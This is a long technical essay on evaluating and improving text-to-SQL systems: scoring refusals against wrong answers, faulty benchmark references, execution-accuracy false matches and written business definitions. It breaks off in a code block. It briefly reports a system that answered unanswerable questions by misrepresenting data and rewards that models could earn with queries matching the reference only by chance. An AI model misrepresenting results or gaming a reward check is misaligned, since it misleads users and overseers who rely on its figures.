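The system with the best score at a penalty of 0 scored below zero at a penalty of 10. Across all 14 systems and four datasets, only two results at a penalty of 10 were higher than the score for refusing every question, and neither came from a useful system. One system scored 51.4 but answered only 9% of the answerable flight questions correctly, while GPT-3.5 without any checks answered 81.5% correctly. The other scored 50.1 on Spider by answering a single question correctly and refusing the rest.

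These results show a weakness in the score as well as in the systems. A justified refusal earns as much as a right answer, so a test with many unanswerable questions can give a high score to a system that hardly ever answers. Rewarding justified refusals also raises how confident a system should be before it answers. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) show in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* that this threshold becomes (X + e)/(1 + X), where X is the penalty for a wrong answer and e is the chance that the question is unanswerable. With a penalty of 1 and an e of 20%, the system should be 60% sure instead of 50%.

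*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on hospital records that used the same scoring, with better results. Most of the questions came from a poll of more than 200 staff at a South Korean university hospital, and the database held the records of 100 patients. Of the 1,167 test questions, 233 were unanswerable. The main score used a penalty of 10, and eight teams completed the task. The gap between a team's scores with and without the penalty shows how many wrong answers it gave.

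| Team | Penalty 0 | Penalty 10 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.2 | 81.3 | 8 |
| PromptMind | 82.6 | 74.9 | 9 |
| ProbGate | 81.9 | 74.2 | 9 |
| KU-DMIS | 72.1 | 59.2 | 15 |
| AIRI NLP | 68.9 | 44.0 | 29 |
| LTRC-IIITH | 66.8 | 43.7 | 27 |
| Saama Technologies | 53.2 | 36.1 | 20 |
| Project PRIMUS | 14.1 | −713.4 | 849 |
| Refuses everything | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Seven of the eight teams beat the system that refuses everything. The winner gave only eight wrong answers but wrongly refused about 130 of the answerable questions, or 14%. The order of the teams depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Saama Technologies gave fewer wrong answers than AIRI NLP but also fewer right ones, and would overtake it at a penalty above about 20.

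The contest was easier than an ordinary deployment in some ways. The teams had 5,124 training examples for a single database, and 100 of the test's 134 types of answerable question also appeared in the training data. Lee and colleagues caution that one successful technique, fine-tuning on the test questions with labels a model predicted, may not work in a live system.

Later work on hospital questions has been less encouraging. *M3* (2025) tested a system with a small open model on 100 of the contest's unanswerable questions. The system refused 69% of them, but it answered twelve by running a real query and misrepresenting the data. Song and colleagues tested five older models as agents on an earlier version of the hospital questions, where only 3% were unanswerable and refusing everything scored 0.03 points per question. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, scored 0.08 with a penalty of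 1 for each wrong answer, −1.08 with a penalty of 4 and −3.02 with a penalty of 9. Adding a monitor that withheld doubtful answers raised the first score to 0.24, but at the higher penalties the result only matched refusing everything. Newer models may do better, but at a penalty of 4, a model gains points by answering only if more than 80% of its answers are right.

### When refusing costs more than it saves

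All these calculations assume that a false refusal does no harm, but it often does, for example when the manager needs the figure for a meeting in ten minutes. If r is the harm from a refusal, in the same units as X, the system should answer when the chance of being right exceeds (X − r)/(1 + X). With an X of 2 and an r of 0.5, the threshold falls from 67% to 50%. If a refusal does as much harm as a wrong answer, the system should always answer.

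Users may also take the question to a tool with no safeguards, for example by pasting an exported table into a general chatbot. Suppose X is 10 and the system is 85% sure of its answer. Answering is worth −0.65 on average and refusing is worth 0, so the system should refuse if users stop there. But if a user then asks a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, the expected result is −2.3. With these invented numbers, refusing does more harm than answering once more than about 28% of refused users turn to the chatbot. A builder could find out what users do after a refusal before making the system stricter.

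In low-stakes exploration, wrong answers can do little harm. An analyst looking for patterns may ask fifty questions in an hour and then rework the two or three interesting results by hand. If a wrong answer does a quarter as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer whenever it is more than 20% sure. The same reasoning applies where someone checks every figure, as long as the check is independent of the system's answer. It no longer applies once an exploratory number ends up in a report, and the system usually can't detect when that happens.

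Refusals also change how people treat the answers they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions. For some participants, the AI withheld advice on a random subset. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance became more willing to accept the remaining advice, apparently because they had less advice to weigh against their own judgment. Participants who didn't consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept it less. The paper cites earlier studies that found that refusals on safety grounds frustrate users.

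The advice in this experiment was always sound, so participants benefited from accepting more of it. With a text-to-SQL system, users who trusted the remaining answers more would also trust the wrong ones more. The less confident group may resemble the business users for whom companies buy these systems. Those users could stop using a system that often refuses, even if its answers are usually right.

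## Measuring wrong answers and refusals separately

To decide how cautious a system should be, a company has to know how many wrong answers and how many refusals it produces. A single accuracy figure shows neither number. Suppose the company tests two systems on the same 100 questions. Of these, 80 can be answered from the database, 10 are ambiguous, and 10 need data that the database doesn't contain.

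| Question | Response | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, data present (80) | Right number | 60 | 60 |
| | Wrong number | 18 | 2 |
| | Refusal | 2 | 18 |
| Ambiguous (10) | Number for a reading the user did not mean | 9 | 1 |
| | Clarifying question | 1 | 9 |
| Data missing (10) | Number | 9 | 1 |
| | Refusal | 1 | 9 |

Both systems got 60 of the 80 clear questions right, so both have an accuracy of 75%. But System A gave 36 wrong numbers and System B gave only 4.

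*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that can refuse to answer by their coverage, the share of all questions they choose to answer, and their selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. A company should also count false refusals, measured here as a share of the clear questions.

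| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clear questions | 75% | 75% |
| Coverage | 96% | 64% |
| Selective accuracy | 62.5% | 93.8% |
| False refusals | 2.5% | 22.5% |

Alrashed and colleagues recommend reporting coverage and selective accuracy separately, because the appropriate penalty for a wrong answer differs between users. With both figures, users can apply their own penalty X. In this example, System A scores 60 − 36X and System B scores 60 − 4X.

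Selective accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. On the 80 clear questions alone, System A is right in 77% of its answers, so a test without the other 20 would make it look much safer. But the test may also contain a larger share of those other questions than the company sees in real use. If only 2% of the company's real questions were ambiguous and another 2% lacked data, System A's selective accuracy would be about 74%. The company should therefore publish the counts for each type of question and weight them by how often that type occurs in real use.

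### Collecting the questions

The best source of test questions is a log of what people have already asked. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) describes how the database company ClickHouse built a test from questions to its in-house data assistant. It started with 501 candidates and kept 201. The first filter removed 26 that were not proper questions or made no sense on their own. Another removed 232 that were unanswerable with the test database's schema. Three models then tried to answer the rest, and ClickHouse dropped 39 questions on which no two models agreed. A legal review removed three more.

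Those filters make sense for comparing models' accuracy, but a test of refusals needs the kinds of question the filters remove. The 232 could go in the missing-data group and the 39 in the ambiguous group, after a person checks them. A test builder can also make an answerable question unanswerable by hiding a column, such as *amount* in the sales manager's database.

Someone has to check that questions meant to be unanswerable really are. The analytics company Hex reports in *Introducing DataBench* that it had to change five tasks it had designed to be impossible, because the model Claude Fable 5 kept finding legitimate ways to work out the answers from other records.

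To find ambiguous questions, two analysts can independently write a query for each question. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure to check their benchmark in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* and found that disagreements about the questions came almost entirely from ambiguous wording. They reworded those questions until only one answer was possible. A test of refusals should instead keep the original wording, along with each analyst's reading and its result.

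The same problem should also appear in several wordings. Stancil, in *Building a better data agent benchmark*, found that a task's description often mattered more than its type. Agents solved hard problems when they had detailed directions and sometimes failed at simple ones when the directions were vague.

Models also can't have memorized private questions. Brown showed 28 models the first 60% of each question from Spider, which has been public since 2018, and asked them to complete it. The model that remembered most reproduced the missing words almost exactly, with a similarity of 0.89 out of 1. On ClickHouse's unpublished questions, the average similarity was 0.06.

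### Running the test and classifying the results

The tester should run each question several times, because a system may give a number on one run and refuse on the next. The tests should use the same settings as the finished product. Hex found that the model Claude Opus 5 did worse at its highest effort levels, where it sometimes abandoned a simple correct answer after further reasoning.

Repeated runs can make a system look better than it is, depending on how the tester scores them. Ma and colleagues ran every question five times. Their best agent was right in 57% of single attempts, but it answered about 70% of the questions correctly at least once. The 70% figure is of little use to a manager, who can't tell which of five different answers is right. The share of questions that the system gets right every time is a more useful addition to the single-attempt score. A question with three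 right answers out of five counts as 0.6 in the single-attempt score, as 1 if one success is enough, and as 0 if every run must succeed.

For each run, the tester records the type of question and whether the system gave a right number, gave a wrong number, refused, asked a clarifying question or showed an error. If the system asks what the user meant, the tester replies with an interpretation chosen in advance and also scores the final answer, because otherwise a system could earn credit for a sensible question and then ignore the reply.

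Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about rare errors. System B gave 4 wrong numbers among 64 answers, an error rate of 6%. The 95% interval runs from about 2.5% to 15%, using the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a margin of error for a percentage. Adding questions would narrow the interval much more than rerunning the same ones, because a system tends to repeat its mistakes.

### Lucky matches and unlucky failures

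Most benchmarks mark answers right or wrong using execution accuracy, which compares the result of the generated query with that of a reference query on one test database. This method can pass a wrong query or fail a correct one.

Alrashed and colleagues found a lucky match in a BIRD question about the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia. The reference query uses `COUNT(city)`, which counts rows, while the model they tested wrote `COUNT(DISTINCT city)`, which counts each city once. Both return the same number because no city in Orange County appears twice. In Loudoun County, 36 rows cover only 16 cities, so the reference query's method would return 36. The reference query is therefore faulty, and a model that made the same mistake would get full marks.

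Queries that match the reference result only by luck seem to be common. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, trained a model by rewarding it when its query returned the same result as the reference query. They then ran VeriEQL, a program that searches for a small database on which two queries give different results, and it found one for 32.8% of the rewarded queries on average. In one case, the reference query averaged the totals of a customer's orders, while the model's query averaged the prices of single items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained one item. The 32.8% may overstate the risk to users, since some of VeriEQL's databases might never occur in practice.

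A reference query that returns no rows is especially easy to match, because any query that returns nothing will pass. Zhu and Choi changed questions with such reference queries before training, so that the model could not earn rewards with a query that always returns nothing.

Conversely, a correct query can be marked wrong because the reference query is wrong. Alrashed and colleagues cite a question about the acres burned in North Carolina in 2006. Its reference query filters on "NY", so a model that correctly filters on "NC" gets no credit.

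The rules for comparing results can also make scoring too lenient or too strict. Renggli and colleagues list six plausible queries for "What ages do people have?", which differ in whether they repeat ages, count them or include missing values. Scoring software that ignores duplicates passes queries that wrongly repeat rows, while software that counts duplicates can fail a reasonable query that lists each age once. Differences in column names can also affect scoring. In Brown's test, 84.9% of the results that ClickHouse scored matched the expected answer only after software had paired up columns with different names.

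### How many reference queries are wrong

Alrashed and colleagues audited the reference queries in Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, a smaller set of questions about databases from the data-science site Kaggle. For each question, a language model invented a small database and gave the answer it expected. Software ran the reference query on that database and rejected the query if its result differed from the expected answer. The check rejected 1,067 reference queries, but it makes mistakes, so the researchers reviewed a sample by hand.

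They divided the rejected queries into six groups, by benchmark and by whether the check had accepted a model's query for the same question. They then drew 15 queries at random from each group.

| Result of the check | Rejected reference queries | Faulty in the sample | Estimated faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the model's query | 358 | 43 of 45 | 345 |
| Rejected the model's query too | 709 | 20 of 45 | 329 |
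| Total | 1,067 | 63 of 90 | 674 |

The 99% interval for the total runs from 359 to 910. It is wide because each group's sample was small and because the researchers added the six groups' limits together, which overstates the uncertainty. "Faulty" also covers more than wrong SQL. By the researchers' breakdown, 42 of the 63 faulty cases had a wrong query, 19 had an ambiguous question, and two returned columns nobody had asked for.

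The paper gives the size of the full set as 3,815 reference queries in one place, but its counts of the queries left after removing the rejected ones imply about 3,898. The estimated 674 faulty queries are 18% of the first total or 17% of the second. The true share is probably higher, because the audit did not look for faults among the queries that the check accepted.

The tables don't support the abstract's claim that over two-thirds of "generator failures" stem from flawed benchmark labels. They count rejected reference queries, not failures by a model. The share of these queries that are faulty is 70% in the sample but only 63% after weighting the groups by size.

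Other audits found more errors, partly because they counted more kinds. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found error rates of 52.8% in a subset of BIRD and 62.8% in a version of Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider. They counted errors in the question, the background knowledge and the query. When they corrected the BIRD questions, the changes in systems' scores ranged from −7% to 31%, and some systems moved nine places in the ranking.

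The estimates for BIRD's reference queries alone are closer together. Alrashed and colleagues' figures imply that about 23% of the 1,534 reference queries in the development set are faulty. Zhu and Choi tested on a corrected version of 498 BIRD questions, in which 26.5% had been changed. Differences of a few points between systems' scores on the original BIRD therefore mean little.

Faulty reference queries can also cause silent failures in products, because developers train models on them. Zhu and Choi corrected about 2,500 of BIRD's training questions and changed the reference query in 52% of them. A model trained on the uncorrected data removed duplicates in only 5 of 30 problems that required it.

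### What is left when the SQL is good

Training on the corrected questions, with some changes to the rewards, produced a model called ReViSQL-BIRD-K2.6, which got 93.8% right on the fully corrected test. BIRD's organizers report 92.96% for human experts, but they measured this on BIRD's own test questions, not the corrected ones, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

Zhu and Choi then examined the remaining failures on two versions of the test, one with corrected questions and one with the original wording. They found 64 failures on 43 problems. In 44 of the failures, the question was ambiguous and the model had chosen a different reading from the reference. One question was about "Fresno schools", and Fresno is both a city and a county. Another was about "single-bonded molecules", which could mean molecules with at least one single bond or molecules with only single bonds. Zhu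 and Choi were judging their own model, and someone else might have blamed it more often.

The 44 failures would still affect users. Someone who meant Fresno County would get a list of the city's schools, with no sign that the model had chosen between the city and the county. Execution accuracy gives no credit for asking what the user meant, so a developer who saw only the score might try to improve the model's SQL when the product needs a way to ask clarifying questions.

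The other 20 failures were the model's own mistakes. In 12 of them, it left out a condition that the data required or misread what a column held. One query for school codes, for example, also returned rows that did not describe schools.

### Making the scores more reliable

A second test database can expose wrong queries that happened to return the right answer on the first. In the earlier example of a join that counts an order twice, the query returns the right total as long as every customer pays in full at once. Adding one customer who pays in two instalments makes it return the wrong total. Testers can also add a duplicate name, a missing value, a tie for first place or an order that nobody has paid for.

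Habibollah and Rafiei (2026) automated this method in *SynSQL*. A language model picks the tables relevant to a question and fills them with invented rows. A second step scores the data and regenerates it if the quality is too low, up to three times. A generated query counts as right only if it matches the reference on both the original and the invented database. For five systems on BIRD, scores fell by 5 to 9 percentage points. On part of Spider 2.0, GPT 5.4's score fell from 40% to between 26% and 30%, depending on which model had invented the data. On Spider, two systems with almost equal scores swapped ranks.

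The method can't fix a wrong reference query, and it can make the resulting scoring errors worse. If a new database listed a city in Orange County twice, the correct query would stop matching BIRD's faulty reference and be marked wrong. Builders should therefore correct the references before they add databases. Some wrong queries also still match by chance, because an empty result is easy to match and BIRD's reference query returned at least one row on only 82% of the invented databases.

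For ambiguous questions, the tester can store every accepted reading with its own result. An answer then counts as right if its number matches one of these results and it states which reading it used. A clarifying question counts as right if the user's reply would settle which reading they meant. The same approach works for clear questions with several right answers. For example, when a question asks for any two papers by an author, Zhu and Choi accept any two titles from the full list.

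People still have to check the references, and one check is often not enough. In Zhu and Choi's project, an expert examined each question before seeing a model's report on it, so that the report would not influence the result. A second expert then repeated the work and found problems in 16.2% of the first corrections. Some questions needed four rounds. The model was right about 90.6% of the errors it flagged, but it found only 24.5% of all errors. A company can use a model to find some faulty references quickly, but it can't assume that the references the model doesn't flag are correct.

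Many newer benchmarks also use models to decide what the right answer is, or whether a system has given it. At ClickHouse, an answer became official if at least two of three models reached it independently. All three agreed on just over half the questions. Brown acknowledges that two models can be wrong in the same way and that nobody knows how often this happened.

Three models from different companies then graded the answers, and no model graded its own family. Some graders were more lenient than others, but none favoured its own family by more than about 1.2 points. Hex uses a single model as the judge, takes the majority verdict of three runs and reports that the runs agreed 96% of the time. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still make the same mistake in all three runs.

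Ma and colleagues compared a model's labels with a person's for why 30 attempts had failed, which is harder to judge than whether they had failed. The labels matched exactly in 20 cases and partly in 3. Two different models agreed well on whether an agent had attempted the question at all (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only moderately on the other causes (0.42 to 0.46). A tester could reasonably let a model separate answers from refusals and have people check the numbers.

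Rule-based scoring can also miss errors. Ma and colleagues' software passes any response that contains the complete right answer, even if it also contains wrong information. A response that gave the sales manager both $500 and $1,000 as the answer would probably pass.

### Where the scores stand

The latest published scores on these benchmarks date from mid-2026, and stronger models have come out since. Google's Gemini-SQL2 led BIRD with 80.04%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Faulty reference answers probably account for part of the gap between these scores and 100%.

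Results on Spider 2.0 are hard to compare. Hex reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% but doesn't describe the set-up. Zhu and Choi reached 55.6% on the version for the Snowflake database system, where Jin and colleagues found errors in 62.8% of the questions they audited. If the 90% refers to that version, a system could score that high only by matching the reference answers to many questions with known errors.

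GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 57%, on the Data Agent Benchmark, Ma and colleagues' set of 104 questions that each require several databases. Hex mentions recent scores of around 85%, but these may come from an earlier version with 54 questions, which EPIC Data Lab describes on the benchmark's leaderboard page.

Hex's DataBench has 100 tasks based on the records of a fictional office-supplies company. Claude Opus 5 led when set to high effort, and Claude Fable 5 scored 85. All models together averaged 75% on questions with a direct answer and 54% on ten tasks where the obvious answer is wrong. In ClickHouse's test, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.6%.

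| Benchmark | Best score | Includes questions to refuse? | What it reports about refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 80% | No | Nothing |
| Spider 2.0 | 90%, according to Hex | No | Nothing |
| Data Agent Benchmark | 57%, or about 85% according to Hex | No | Failures to attempt a question, about 1% of wrong answers |
| DataBench | At least 85% | Yes, some | No separate figure |
| ClickHouse's test | 77% | No, ClickHouse removed them | Failures to attempt a question, as a share of each model's failures |

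DataBench comes closest to testing justified refusals. One of its tasks asks whether a marketing campaign was worth the money, but the data needed to judge this doesn't exist. A model confidently answered that the campaign wasn't worth it. Hex combines such tasks with the others in one score, so a reader can't tell how often each model refused when it should have.

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo et al., 2026) tests whether a model can complete a task through conversation, which is closer to asking for clarification than to refusing. GPT-5, now an old model, completed 8.67% of the tasks in one setting and 17% in the other.

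ClickHouse's figures give some idea of how models fail. Gemini 2.5 Flash made no attempt in 34% of its failures, while seven of the ten best models had no failures of this kind. Because ClickHouse had removed questions that the schema could not answer, any refusals were false refusals. There were almost no errors when running queries, so nearly all the failures of those seven models were wrong answers, apart from runs that hit a limit on the number of steps.

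## Giving the model written business definitions

Many of these wrong answers come from facts about the company that no schema contains, such as finance's rule for revenue. The company can write those facts down and add them to the prompt. The industry's name for a maintained set of such definitions is a semantic layer. Some companies build it into software that writes the query, but it can also be a plain text document. Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* puts the work of writing a short one at an afternoon of an analyst's time. (Cube sells semantic layers.)

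### What the document contains

According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, such a document usually covers which table to use for which kind of question, how to calculate each measure, how to link the tables, how the data encode things, and how to read vague words. Suppose the sales manager's company also had a table of daily stock counts and an old copy of its orders. Its document might include these lines:

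```
Sales questions: use the table orders. orders_old is an outdated copy.
Revenue: add up orders.amount where status = 'paid' and the customer's
  account_type = 'ordinary'. Group by the calendar month of order_date.
"Last month": the previous calendar month, not the last 30 days.
Stock: one count per product per day. Use the latest day; never add up days.
Profit: not defined, because the database holds no costs. Do not estimate it.
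```

With the document, the model still has to write the SQL, but it no longer has to guess which orders count as revenue or which days make up last month. It can look up "revenue" and copy the two filters, then look up "last month" and fill in the dates for November. Without the document, wrong guesses gave the manager $1,000, $700 or $600.

Some entries record facts that nobody could work out from the schema. At the drug company GSK, staff asked how many follow-up letters had gone out to patients, but the safety database has no table of letters. *Automating pharmacovigilance evidence generation* (Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that solved this. Letters are attachments to a case, and a follow-up letter has "FU Attempt" in its classification.

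The line about profit is meant to make the model refuse to answer. *GROUND* (2026) has a similar entry for customer lifetime value in its definitions for vehicle-repair data: "Not defined in the semantic layer. Do not invent a formula." The model may not follow such an entry, or a written rule about who may see which rows, so a company shouldn't rely on the document to protect confidential data.

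### The Contoso experiment

Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for Cube, tested a document of this kind in April 2026. They used Contoso, Microsoft's sample database for a fictional retailer, with 25 tables and sales from 2007 to 2009. They prepared 100 questions, each with a reference query, at five levels of difficulty, from simple counts to questions that use vague business terms.

Three models answered every question twice, once with only the schema and once with the document as well. They had one attempt each time and no tools. The document had 8,969 characters, or about three pages, although it is also described in the paper as a 4 KB file.

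Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the rows matched those of the reference query. The main score ignored harmless differences, such as a percentage in place of a decimal. One reference query was too heavy for the database to finish, which left 99 questions.

| Model | Schema only | With the document | Went from wrong to right | Went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
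| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

Gains this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between the models could easily be, so on this test the document mattered more than the choice of model. However, the test covered only three models of similar strength, and 99 questions are too few to detect a five-point gap reliably. With the document, each model also got between four and eight questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it. Some of these losses may be ordinary variation, since Rumiantsau and Fokeev ran each question only once per set-up.

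Most of the errors that disappeared were of a few kinds:

- The stock table holds a count for each product and store on each day. With only the schema, models often added up all the days and returned totals about 1,000 times too high. The document had a rule to use the latest count.
- One table holds online sales and another holds sales from all channels. In this dataset, "sales" on its own means online sales, and the models often picked the wrong table.
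- The data end on 31 December 2009. Models counted "last quarter" back from today's date and found nothing.
- Promotion number 1 means "no discount", so a calculation of discounts has to leave it out.
- Measures such as return rate and inventory turnover have set formulas, which the models had replaced with plausible approximations.

A manager would probably have noticed the huge stock totals and the empty results, but not a sales figure from the wrong table.

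About 31% of the results were still wrong with the document. Many of the failed questions needed percentiles, correlations or rankings with thresholds, which had no entry in the document. Others needed long queries in which a small slip changed the rows, and a few had ambiguous wording. Cube's *semantic-layer-benchmark*, the public repository for the experiment, calls 68% "a floor, not a ceiling". Rumiantsau and Fokeev expect that more entries would fix such errors, but they did not test a longer document.

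### Whether silent failures fell

Rumiantsau and Fokeev argue that the document makes failures less likely to be silent, but they report no rate for silent failures and leave that count to future work. Cube has released every query with the rows it returned and any error message, so others could count the silent failures. The repository's description doesn't include a count.

Even that count would reveal little about refusals. Every question had a reference answer and the model was supposed to write SQL each time, so any refusal would have been a false refusal. The experiment measured how often written definitions corrected wrong answers, but did not test whether a model with the document refuses when the data are missing.

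If all the remaining failures were silent, GPT-5.4 gave 45 right and 54 wrong answers with only the schema, so its score falls below zero once the penalty X from earlier passes 0.8. With the document, it gave 68 right and 31 wrong, which raises that limit to 2.2. The document makes the system useful to more companies, but a company where one wrong number cancels out three right ones would still be better off without the system.

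The gain may be larger than a typical company would see, for several reasons. Cube has a commercial interest in the result. The analyst who wrote the document knew the dataset and, according to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, had not seen the questions "in their final form", so the analyst may have seen drafts. Rumiantsau and Fokeev also chose some questions because the answers depended on quirks of the data, and the document covers many of the same quirks.

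A smaller concern is that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the models tested and belongs to the same family as another. Because it judged both set-ups, any preference for its own family should mostly cancel out when the gain is calculated, but it could still distort the comparison between models.

### A drug-safety database

The study at GSK found a much larger gain on a much larger database. (Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite it as Bayer's, but its authors worked for or with GSK.) Painter and colleagues took 60 questions from the logs of a safety database with more than 500 tables. GPT-4 got 8.3% right when given a 290-page export of the schema, and 78.3% when the system also had a document by the company's safety-data experts. In a third test, they removed the document and cut the schema to the 33 tables the reference queries needed. Only 10% of the queries passed, so a smaller schema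 could not replace the definitions.

The study first appeared in 2024, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The 8.3% is also low partly because of the system around the model. That system searched the material for the seven most relevant passages, each about 1,000 characters long, and passed only those to GPT-4, so the model did not receive most of the schema. The document described 33 tables, apparently those the reference queries used, so it fitted the test questions unusually well.

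Painter and colleagues told GPT-4 to admit when it could not write a query, but they counted refusals and badly wrong queries together as failures. These fell from 47 without the document to 5 with it. The number of queries in a separate category, those that ran but needed one or two edits or returned extra columns, stayed at eight. A user who can't read SQL could easily mistake the result of such a query for a right answer.

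### Long company documents

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains. Its 1,066 questions come from business users at one company and cover topics such as treasury, finance and human resources. Nearly all depend on the company's internal rules. Most come with a document of several thousand words, and the experts who wrote the reference queries also picked out short extracts with the rules each question needs.

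Without the documents or the extracts, the best of eight systems answered 6.8% of the questions correctly. That system was Claude Code, an agent that can run queries and revise them, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It answered 15.9% correctly with the documents and 21.4% with the extracts. Liao and colleagues also gave 212 of the questions to human experts.

| Material, besides the schema | Claude Code | Human experts |
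|---|---|---|
| Question only | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Question and full document | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| Question and short extracts | 20.3% | 84.0% |

The experts gained far more from the extracts than from the full documents, which suggests that people also struggle to find the right rule in a long text. The agent failed on four in five questions even when given the right rules, so better document search would not have been enough. Accuracy on finance questions, which need long queries with many steps, stayed close to 0% for all the systems even with extracts.

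Most of the failures were probably silent. Liao and colleagues classified 982 wrong queries by one model, Qwen 3.6 Max, and found that 54.6% had a wrong filter and 14.4% covered the wrong data, such as the wrong reporting period. The accuracy figures may not apply to other companies, because all the questions come from one company.

### Rules that the model looks up

How a model receives business definitions can matter as much as whether it has them. Ye (2026) tested this in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* using DABStep, a benchmark about card payments and the fees merchants pay. In its fee table, an empty field means the fee applies to every value of that field, which a model can't infer from the column names.

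Ye compared four set-ups. The first supplied only the schema, and the second added the benchmark's manual to the prompt. The third gave the model tools to look up individual definitions, which Ye had written from the manual. The fourth had the same tools but blank entries, to show how much the tools contribute without the text. These are the results on the hard questions.

| Model | Schema only | Manual in the prompt | Lookup, blank entries | Lookup, full entries |
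|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.9% | 22.9% | 19.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% | 42.9% | 22.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 23.8% | 38.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 37.0% | 50.3% | 51.2% | 77.4% |

Filling in the blank entries added 26 to 36 points, so the text accounts for most of the gain. But Claude Sonnet 5 hardly benefited from having the whole manual in its prompt. With the manual, its query for the average fee on a €50 credit transaction left out the fees with an empty field and returned 0.353053 instead of 0.352294, an error few readers would notice. It returned the same wrong number with the schema alone.

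Ye's explanation is that the rule was buried in a prompt of 24,000 characters, while a lookup provides it when the model needs it. The definitions totaled 60,000 characters, more than the manual, but the model read only the entries it requested. On questions that needed six particular conditions, GPT-5.6 wrote all six 98% of the time with the lookup and 4% with the manual.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because Ye's definitions clarify three points that the manual leaves open, including that some columns use an empty list instead of a null to mean "every value". Most of the hard questions are also about fees, and the lookup had no clear advantage on the few that aren't.

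Rumiantsau and Fokeev, however, mention an unpublished test in which an agent that searched for equivalent knowledge did no better than a model given only the schema. Their three-page document worked well when the model got all of it at once. A company with a short document can therefore start by putting it all in the prompt, and should compare that with having the model search the document as it grows.

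Having the right definition doesn't guarantee that the model applies it. On 176 of Ye's questions, the definitions were complete enough for a program to calculate every answer correctly. The models that could look up the definitions answered between 61% and 95% of these questions correctly.

### Writing the entries

A useful entry covers one measure and gives its usual name, formula, table, date column and the filters it always needs. *GROUND* follows this pattern. Its entry for the number of repair orders also includes a note that the rows describe lines within an order, so the query must count orders, not rows. The note guards against the kind of double counting that turned a total of 150 into 250 in the earlier example.

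Existing manuals are a good source of definitions, but they leave gaps, as Ye found with the empty lists. Someone who knows the data should check each rule against the tables. Wrong answers that users have reported are another source, because each one points to a rule that the model lacked or misread.

The company should then test the document on questions that its writer did not use. Running each question several times with and without the document shows which answers it improves and which correct answers it makes wrong. The test should also include questions that the database can't answer.

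Written definitions need a new test when the model changes, because another model may read the same text differently. MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* reports a score of 100% on DABStep with definitions tuned to one model, and calls the result a description of how that model reads the data.

### When a definition goes out of date

A written definition can cause silent failures as well as prevent them. Suppose the company starts to mark orders paid by bank transfer as "settled", and nobody updates the rule that revenue includes only "paid" orders. The model follows the rule correctly and leaves those orders out of revenue. Asking again, or asking a different model, gives the same wrong figure because the rule hasn't changed. The figure may look more trustworthy than a guess, since it matches the company's official definition.

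Even after a company updates the document, saved reports and example queries may still follow the old rule. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, give the example of a company that sells something for 100 in January and refunds 20 in February. The old definition subtracts a refund from revenue in the month it occurs, so January's revenue is 100, while the new one subtracts it in the month of the sale, so January's revenue is 80. If every refund so far has occurred in the same month as its sale, the old query still returns the right number, and comparing its result with the new query's does not show that it uses the old definition.

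To test how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues invented 32 pairs of old and new definitions and had two small models write queries for them. Of the 64 queries written for an old definition, 56 did not fit the new one. The change of definition explains only part of this, because 88 of all 128 queries did not fit the definition the model had been given. Of these 144 mismatches, 63 still produced the right value on the current data, so a company that checked only its current numbers would have missed them.

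Each entry therefore needs an owner and a start date. The owner should hear about changes to the tables as well as the rules, since Painter and colleagues warn that a new schema can make a document less useful. Old versions should stay available, with an end date, because someone may need to reproduce last year's report under last year's rule. When a rule changes, the owner should find the saved queries that use it and run them on a few invented rows for which the old and new rules give different results. To test the refund rule, one January sale refunded in February is enough.

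## Letting software build the query from approved definitions

A model can misread a written definition or leave part of it out, and the database will still run the resulting SQL. A company can avoid this by having the model choose from a list of approved measures and categories while ordinary software writes the query. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes this kind of semantic layer as a formal mapping from business terms to the database that also limits which joins and filters a query may use.

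### From a choice to a query

The sales manager's company would first have to write its definitions in a form that software can read. A simplified version might look like this:

```
measures:
  revenue:
    sum: orders.amount
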